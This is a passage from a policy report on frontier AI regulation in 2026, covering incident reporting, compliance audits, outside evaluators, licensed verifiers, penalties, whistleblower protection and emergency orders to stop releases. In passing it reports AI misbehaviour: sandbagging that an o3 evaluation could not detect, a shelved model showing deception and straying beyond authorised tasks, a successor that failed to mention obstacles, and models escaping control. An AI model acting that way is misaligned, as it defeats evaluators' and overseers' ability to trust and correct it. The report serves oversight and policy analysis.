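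Nothing in the incident definitions clearly required the companies to report this. A researcher who asks a model to find a flaw in an encryption method, and gets one, has not lost control of the model. Nobody has been injured or has broken into a computer. Even the broad federal definition of a control incident doesn't cover the discovery, because it requires the agent to do something nobody told it to do. The discovery is a near miss only if it makes such an event likely. Yet a practical attack on a widely used encryption method could do far more damage than 20 false visa applications.

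Routine reports follow a release date or a quarterly schedule, so they might not reveal such a discovery for months. The EU Code comes closest to requiring an early warning, because a signatory must update its model report if it has reason to believe that new facts have materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. But that duty helps little if the model is still internal and the company has not yet written a model report.

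### Reporting a capability when a developer finds it

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" with one another. This agreement creates no legal duty to tell a government. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members implement and use the agreement.

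Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to make developers report any capability on a set list would fill more of the gap. The cryptography case suggests that such a duty should also cover particular discoveries. A legislature could write:

> A large frontier developer must notify the agency within 72 hours of obtaining credible evidence that a model (a) has a capability listed in Schedule 1, or (b) has produced a method, not publicly known, of causing catastrophic harm. This duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model and whether or not anyone has been harmed. The first notice must identify the model, summarise the evidence and state who has access to the model and the findings.

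Part (a) is easier to apply because the developer knows in advance what to look for, but legislators will leave some capabilities off the list. Part (b) covers surprises but leads to more argument over what is credible and how much harm a method could cause. Suppose a model proposes a faster attack on an encryption method. If the attack would still take a thousand years, the developer might reasonably regard it as ordinary mathematics. If it would take a week, the developer should report it before a full investigation confirms every step.

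The notice should leave out the attack itself. The people who maintain the affected software need the technical details to repair it, but an official who supervises AI models mainly needs to know that a model can find such weaknesses and who can use it. Leaving out the details would let the developer warn the supervisor quickly without giving another office instructions that someone might steal. Telling other developers too, as Kolt and Brass suggest, would help them test their own models, but they should also receive only the general warning while the weakness is unrepaired.

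A government may also react to an early report in ways that discourage the next one. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' joint statement announced no pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause may sometimes be right, but a developer that expects one after every report has a reason to investigate for longer before it tells anyone.

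### The cost of reporting too much

A broad reporting duty can send officials more minor incidents than they can handle. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs to find incidents like the Medicare breach. If an agent crosses a boundary in one run per million, two billion runs will produce 2,000 cases. An analyst who spends half a day on each would need more than four working years to read them, and might not reach the one serious breach until near the end. Developers would also have to take engineers away from fixing the problem to write the reports.

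Near misses are still worth collecting. Hoefer argues that a body of reports can show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Officials don't need each report within 72 hours to learn this. A developer could report serious incidents immediately and send near misses monthly in a standard format, grouped by cause. It would have to report a group sooner if that failure became more frequent or affected systems outside the company.

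Candid reporting also carries legal risk. A good incident report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. According to act legal, the European Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which addresses part of this concern. GovAI recommends pilot "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

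In November, the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. Eastland reports that officials feared existing standards were discouraging companies from sharing information. But broad protection could shield companies whose carelessness caused an incident. A legislature could limit that risk by barring agencies from using a prompt report as evidence against the company, while letting them act on evidence they find elsewhere. It could also withdraw the protection from a company that hid the event or left out facts it knew.

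## Checking the developer's account

Someone checking a developer's account of its model can ask whether the developer followed the required process, whether its reported results are right, or whether the model is safe enough. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. Heron, the invented model, failed in all 30 of its attempts to take control of a simulated company network. An auditor might confirm that the developer ran every attempt it had promised. An outside evaluator might then allow more tokens, rerun the eight attempts that had hit the token limit, and see Heron succeed in two. Someone would still have to decide whether Heron's safeguards make it safe enough to release.

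| Question | Type of check | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its process? | Compliance audit | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Are its reported results right? | Independent testing | Outside evaluators under the EU Code; tests by the AI Office, AISI and CAISI |
| Is the model safe enough? | Safety assessment | Licensed verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act |

### Compliance audits

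Illinois's yearly audits start on 1 January 2028. Each large developer will hire an independent auditor to check whether the company published and followed its framework, and whether its transparency reports included the required risk summaries. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material departures, recommend corrections and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

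Even a check on process requires technical judgement. Suppose a framework promises five attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks, but staff in a hurry give the model only one attempt at ten of them. The company has run 960 of the 1,000 attempts it promised, but that may not amount to substantial compliance. If those ten tasks were the hardest, the missing attempts could have revealed the model's most dangerous ability.

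An auditor can't do much about a weak framework, such as one that promises only that senior staff will discuss published research. A yearly audit can also come long after a release, so it is better at discouraging broken promises than at catching a dangerous model in time.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a very similar audit but strengthen the frameworks that the auditor checks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for those frameworks and would have to review the requirements every year. If they included a proper hacking test, a company could no longer pass its audit by promising a discussion.

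### Outside evaluators

The EU Code asks a developer to engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months afterwards for its most capable ones. The Code's recommended minimum of 20 business days also applies to these evaluators. A new model is exempt if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. This exception saves money on minor updates, but a developer whose own tests miss a new ability might wrongly skip the outside test that would have found it.

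Evaluators' access to a model matters as much as the time they have to test it. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission from the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) cites METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. If o3 had deliberately done badly, METR could not have detected it without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Uuk also cites research showing that outside evaluators can typically only send a model questions and read its answers, without examining its weights or internal activity.

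An evaluator with so little access will struggle to confirm a developer's claim that its model lacks an ability.

### The AI Office's powers to test models

The AI Office can demand documents and, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, rather than relying on evaluators that the developer chose. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but a company could argue for months over what the quoted phrase covers.

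In March 2026 the European Commission published a draft implementing regulation, a secondary law setting out how it will use these powers. The draft lists the model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It would also let the Commission make a company turn off any logging that could track the tests. A company that could watch the tests might adapt its model to pass them, much as Volkswagen adapted its cars' software to pass emissions tests.

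Uuk supports both provisions but identifies several gaps in the draft:

- It sets no minimum length for an evaluation.
- It doesn't make clear that officials can test a version of the model without safeguards, which might reveal abilities that the public version hides.
- It doesn't require the Commission to publish even a summary of what it finds.
- It doesn't expressly protect the identity of a business that complains about the developer whose model it uses. Such a business might fear higher prices or losing access to the model.

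The Commission could have fixed any of these problems in the final regulation.

The AI Office can check whether a company kept to its framework, repeat the company's tests and reject its conclusion that a risk is acceptable. Its investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack began with a narrower problem, the company's insufficient disclosure. Officials can show that a company's account is incomplete more easily than they can show that its model is unsafe, so early cases may well concern disclosure.

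### Britain's voluntary system

Britain has one of the world's strongest government testing bodies, AISI, but no law that requires developers to let it test their models. In November 2026, a cross-party committee of MPs called for one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act if AISI considers its model more dangerous than the company does.

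The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. It argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It also argued on economic grounds that people will be slower to use AI if they don't trust it, and that Britain could export its expertise in testing.

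The government rejected mandatory testing less than three weeks later. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to models developed overseas if it required testing by law (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him calling the loss of that access "counterproductive". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister.

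Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. A developer that had to give British officials a model weeks before release might launch it later in Britain than elsewhere. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and it is gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

However, legal duties don't necessarily drive developers away. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's Code, even though the EU can test their models itself. The EU is a much larger market than Britain, though, and can ask for more. Britain could also lose access without passing any law, as the US export control directive against two Anthropic models showed in June.

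A narrower British law might give AISI the right to test models only once they are on sale in Britain. Developers would have less reason to delay a launch, but AISI would still depend on their goodwill to look for dangers before the public could use a model.

### Safety assessments under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to hire a private body, called an "independent verification organisation", to assess it, in addition to its compliance auditor. The Under Secretary would license these organisations.

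To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. Once licensed, it would assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only inside the company. It would judge whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines by weighing a model's expected benefits against its risks.

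The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before officials see it. If a report arrives on 1 March and recommends corrections, the process continues like this:

- **By 15 March:** The developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
- **Within seven days of that reply:** The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
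- **By 31 March:** The developer sends the government a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If the verifier learns something that undermines an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to send a supplementary report. It must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The verifier answers a substantive question, but most of the developer's duties are still procedural. The July text penalises a developer that doesn't hire a verifier, refuses it access, misses a report or misleads the government. It has no separate penalty for a developer that receives a bad assessment or tells the verifier it will take only half of the recommended actions. An adverse opinion would still put pressure on the developer through publicity and could lead to an emergency order. The regulations must also cover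 "circumstances mandating corrective action", so officials might be able to make some recommendations binding.

Verifiers have a strong reason to be careful, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This exception encourages verifiers to report problems, but it might also lead them to recommend every safeguard they can think of, to protect their licences if something goes wrong.

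The July text also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, it might be that few organisations would accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing, so the public would depend heavily on the Under Secretary to detect poor work.

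Supporters hope competition will improve the checks. Fathom, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. OpenAI has also endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Building that market would take time. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers might not have to hire a verifier until mid-2028 or later.

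The November revision also covers recursive self-improvement, so verifiers would have to judge how well a company controls its automated research, as well as its safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has already tried to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

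METR needed the company's internal records to find this problem. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that the August report existed and covered the right subjects without noticing it. An evaluator who tested only one finished model would probably have missed it too, because the test would show what the model could do but not how quickly the company was improving its models.

Readers can't fully check METR's work, however. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company accelerated its research would be useful to rivals. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and Anthropic, the company under review, decided what to remove.

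An official could review such redactions without making the evidence public. Under the July FRONTIER text, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction in a safety assessment as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified, and could read the full report.

Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, and the policy allows either basis.

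### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors without waiting for a federal law. The accord they signed with the White House in September 2026 contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines in December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

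The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the internal standards that the auditor might check. The auditor could spend that month helping to improve the standards, but it would then be checking rules it had helped to write.

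The accord could still give these companies and their auditors a year's experience of what works before Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. Nvidia, which is best known for making AI chips, also signed it.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

Illinois prohibits an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting payment that depends on its findings. The July FRONTIER text has similar rules for compliance auditors. Under both, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings.

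The small number of developers adds to the pressure on verifiers to please their clients, because a verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. A legislature could reduce this pressure by having developers pay into a common fund and letting an official assign the verifiers. The July text lets developers choose their verifiers, but requires each verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to disclose its sources of funding. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent.

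Experts who work for a government can have conflicts of interest too. The EU's draft regulation would cover an expert's ties to developers over the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years at employment in the drug industry, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the previous five years. Uuk observes that the draft mentions contracts but not research grants, free computing power or seats on advisory boards, all of which could influence an expert. The draft also doesn't require experts to declare their conflicts.

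Strict rules could exclude most of the people who know how to do the work, because many of them learned it at AI companies. Uuk therefore proposes a transition period. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer if they had ended their current ties. After that, any conflict of interest with a developer in the previous year would disqualify them. Under both rules, evaluators would have to wait 12 months after an evaluation before working for a developer, so that they couldn't give a favourable assessment in the hope of a job.

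People move between these roles, and the field is small, as the notes to a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues show. The report calls for California to strengthen its system of outside assessment, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has since joined OpenAI. This doesn't suggest that his advice was biased, but a ban on such moves would affect a large share of the available experts.

### What a violation costs

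A developer's willingness to cooperate with a checker depends partly on what happens if it refuses. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $2 billion in turnover could be fined up to $60 million.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty for this company | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.05% |
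| New York and Illinois | $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.15% |
| EU AI Act | $60 million | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | $1 million per violation per day; $90 million if it lasts 90 days | 4.5% after 90 days |

California's total could be higher if a company broke several duties, and a court might have to decide whether skipping the same test on three models was one violation or three. California's total would match the EU maximum only after 60 violations. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026), which puts much more pressure on a company that is withholding documents than on one that skipped a test once.

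Now suppose the company expects a new model to increase its revenue by 10%, or $200 million a year. Each day of delay costs it about $550,000. A $1 million fine is less than the revenue lost in two days, so the company would do better financially to skip a week of testing and pay the fine. A $60 million fine equals the revenue lost in about 110 days.

The company also has to consider its chance of being caught. If that chance is 10%, the expected fine falls to $100,000 in California, equal to about four hours of delay, and $6 million in the EU, or about 11 days. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself, which is one reason for a government to pay for competent checkers.

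These figures leave out lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the company's reputation, any of which could cost more than the fine. They are also based on the maximum penalty, and regulators often impose less.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that an auditor might not think to ask about. California prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing risk who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. All other employees in California are protected if they report a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company faked a test result is therefore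 protected, but one who reports that a lawful release is dangerous may not be.

Illinois has similar rules and also lets risk staff report to its emergency management agency. A separate change to the state's Whistleblower Act protects employees who disclose a violation in good faith. It doesn't specify a recipient, so it may cover disclosures to journalists. In Europe, the AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers, and employees whose contracts come under EU law are protected from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool but would not normally be protected.

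Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The first draft of the wider federal package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. An employee could use this channel to report that a model had escaped its developer's control, but not that the company had misled its auditor.

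### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows why it matters whom employees may talk to. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

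The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't establish who is right. A company has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and not every disclosure to an evaluator is acceptable just because the evaluator means well. But evaluators often depend on employees to tell them what a test result means or which records to ask for. If employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly, they may answer only the exact question they are asked.

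California's protections don't clearly cover such conversations, because an outside evaluator is not a government authority, a manager or a colleague. A law that requires outside evaluation could also prohibit retaliation against employees who answer an evaluator's questions truthfully. It could require a written agreement, before the evaluation starts, on what staff may share and how. The company could still punish an employee who sent the evaluator a secret that the agreement excluded, and either side could cite the agreement in a dispute.

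## Deciding when a release must be stopped

Testing has a substantive consequence when a bad enough result requires the developer to withhold the model, or lets a government force it to. Someone has to decide how much danger is too much, and someone needs the power to enforce that limit. Under the laws in force in 2026, developers mostly set the limit themselves. Several bills and drafts in Washington would let officials or judges decide instead.

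### Limits that developers set

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to develop, sell and use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached, so they have to consider more dangerous capabilities in advance. If a model reaches an unacceptable level, or soon will, the company must restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards, and assess the risk again before going further.

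The safety margin that the Code requires can determine whether a release must be stopped. Suppose a developer considers a 10% success rate at taking over a company network unacceptable, and sets its working limit at 5% to allow for errors in testing. Heron, the invented model that failed all 30 of its attempts, could still have a true success rate as high as 9.5%. The developer would need at least 59 attempts without a success to claim with 95% confidence that Heron was below the working limit.

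A rival could set its limit at 30% and defend that figure to the AI Office. If officials disagree, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standards (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of those standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

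This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch date without a legal order. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. The company might decide differently if the repair took a year and its rivals kept releasing models.

OpenAI also chose the tests and the pass mark. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but that they more often failed in two tests to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI evidently considered these results good enough. An outsider can't easily tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was, or whether the company would apply the same pass mark next time.

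### Weighing benefits against risk

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Licensed verifiers would apply this test to the largest developers.

The bill doesn't prescribe a calculation, but the obvious one is to multiply each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion of benefits in the year before a better model replaces it. Over the same year, it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is

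(1 ÷ 10,000) × $1 trillion = $100 million.

The benefits are 100 times as large as the expected harm, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were just under 1 in 100. But if the law capped the chance of such a loss at 1 in a million, the model would fail however large its benefits were, because its risk is 100 times too high.

Supporters of weighing can argue that a ceiling leaves out a model's benefits. It would treat a model that greatly speeds up vaccine research the same as an equally risky model that writes advertisements, even though the first might save more lives than it endangers. If officials valued each life at $10 million, the $1 trillion loss would represent 100,000 deaths. A model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing that many deaths would kill ten people on average but might save thousands.

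Supporters of a ceiling can reply that the people who would die are not necessarily the ones who benefit, and that an average hides the possibility of a disaster from which society can't recover. The risks also accumulate. If developers release 50 models, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.5%. If each model has a 1-in-100 chance, roughly the most the benefit test would allow in this example, the total is

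1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

The test judges each model separately, so all 50 could pass.

Both rules depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. Experts might put the chance of disaster in this example anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 50. The expected loss would then be between $1 million and $20 billion, and the benefit test would give no clear answer. A ceiling of 1 in a million is even harder to apply, because no existing evaluation can show that a risk is that low. The outcome would depend mainly on who had the burden of proof, because a developer could almost never prove that its model was below the ceiling, and a government could almost never prove that it was above.

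The July definition also compares total benefits with total risk, so it doesn't clearly require a cheap improvement to a model that already passes. If a $1 million filter would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it would reduce the expected loss by $90 million. A court applying a duty of reasonable care, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, might well expect the developer to install it.

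The second gap is in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. A developer could argue that a 1-in-10,000 chance isn't material and so falls outside the definition. The size of the possible loss is a good reason to reject that argument, but the July text doesn't settle the question.

### Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act

A model that failed the benefit test could still go on sale, because the July text lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a model only after separately finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill left developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

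How serious this gap is depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The Secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model is available, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, since any model with a catastrophic risk would qualify. If a court agreed with the developer, the Secretary could stop a model that was about to help with an attack but not one that would slowly make attacks more common.

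An emergency order could cover development, deployment or use inside the company, and it could be partial. For example, the Secretary might bar anonymous customers from a model while letting hospitals keep using it. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too close for that, the order could come first. The sequence for an order served on 1 March would be:

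- **1 March:** The provisional order takes effect.
- **By 11 March:** The developer can apply for an expedited hearing.
- **By 10 April:** If the developer applied on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **By 15 April:** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.

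A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to state what would end it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift it.

The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by distilling the suspended model into a new one. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's other penalties for developers, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

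The bill went to House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Trahan's November revision also lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a model could be blocked under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

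These thresholds resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary acts first, and a court can later overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators.

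The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could still consider it, since the government's case would mostly be about that harm, but of the two harms, the draft names only the one that favors refusing an order.

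The two procedures lead to different mistakes. If the Secretary wrongly suspends a safe model under the FRONTIER Act, its developer could lose 45 days of sales before a court can review the order. A company that loses $550,000 a day would lose about $25 million. If the Commerce Department must instead go to court before it can stop a dangerous model, the public could remain exposed while lawyers argue over evidence that few judges are trained to assess.

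Anthropic's draft would also prevent other federal agencies, state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. He also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Still, he praises the draft's provisions on company security and credits it for addressing containment failures and the automation of AI research.

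After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

### Government standards and approval before release

An emergency power is useful against a danger that officials have already recognised, while a safety standard applies to every new model, whether or not officials suspect it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. An August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) combines the two powers. The government would update its standards on a fixed cycle and penalise companies that fall short. It would keep emergency orders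 for dangers the standards don't cover, and courts would promptly review those orders.

The SAFE AI Act draft is closest to this approach. Models would have to meet government standards, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before people use their systems widely, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

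The draft would also let CAISI act before a dangerous model exists. CAISI could limit how quickly a company increases its models' capabilities or the resources it uses to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A cap on resources such as computing power would be easier to enforce than a cap on capabilities, but it would not limit improvements from better algorithms. A cap on capabilities could, for example, limit each release to a gain of five points on Anthropic's capability index. This would have allowed Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which gained three points, and stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gained seven, although differences in testing might explain part of that gain.

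The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas for regulation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, his bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing, whereas the SAFE draft assigns it to government staff.

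| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | It presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with later court review |
| Anthropic's draft | It presents a foreseeable and imminent risk from a short list of dangers | Federal court, if the Commerce Department applies |
| SAFE AI Act draft | It seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary |
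| MONITOR Act | It has no approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

The model discussed earlier, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, would pass the July FRONTIER Act's benefit test, and a court would probably not find the danger imminent under Anthropic's draft. Under the SAFE draft, the outcome would depend on the standard officials wrote. The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it, whereas a law that relies on emergency orders would allow the release unless the regulator acted.

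Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three bills before Congress in December, but worry about its timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, its standards might not apply until July 2028.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a different approach, a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

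### From voluntary access to control of releases

While Congress considered these powers, the executive branch was already influencing releases. The Trump administration had previously largely dismissed national security concerns about AI and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces this change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws.

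Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, called for voluntary access to leading models up to 30 days before release and expressly created no licensing requirement, so at least on paper, a developer could decline.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The directive was aimed at people who weren't US citizens, but Americans lost access too, possibly because an online service can rarely check every customer's citizenship.

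OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Although a request is not an order, a company has strong reasons to agree when the government can also restrict exports. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

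Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety standard. They are designed to control which technology foreigners may have, so they suit the risk that a rival state will use a model to hack American networks. They are much less suited to the risk that a model will escape from its developer's computers in California, which could happen without any export.

### Unpublished criteria

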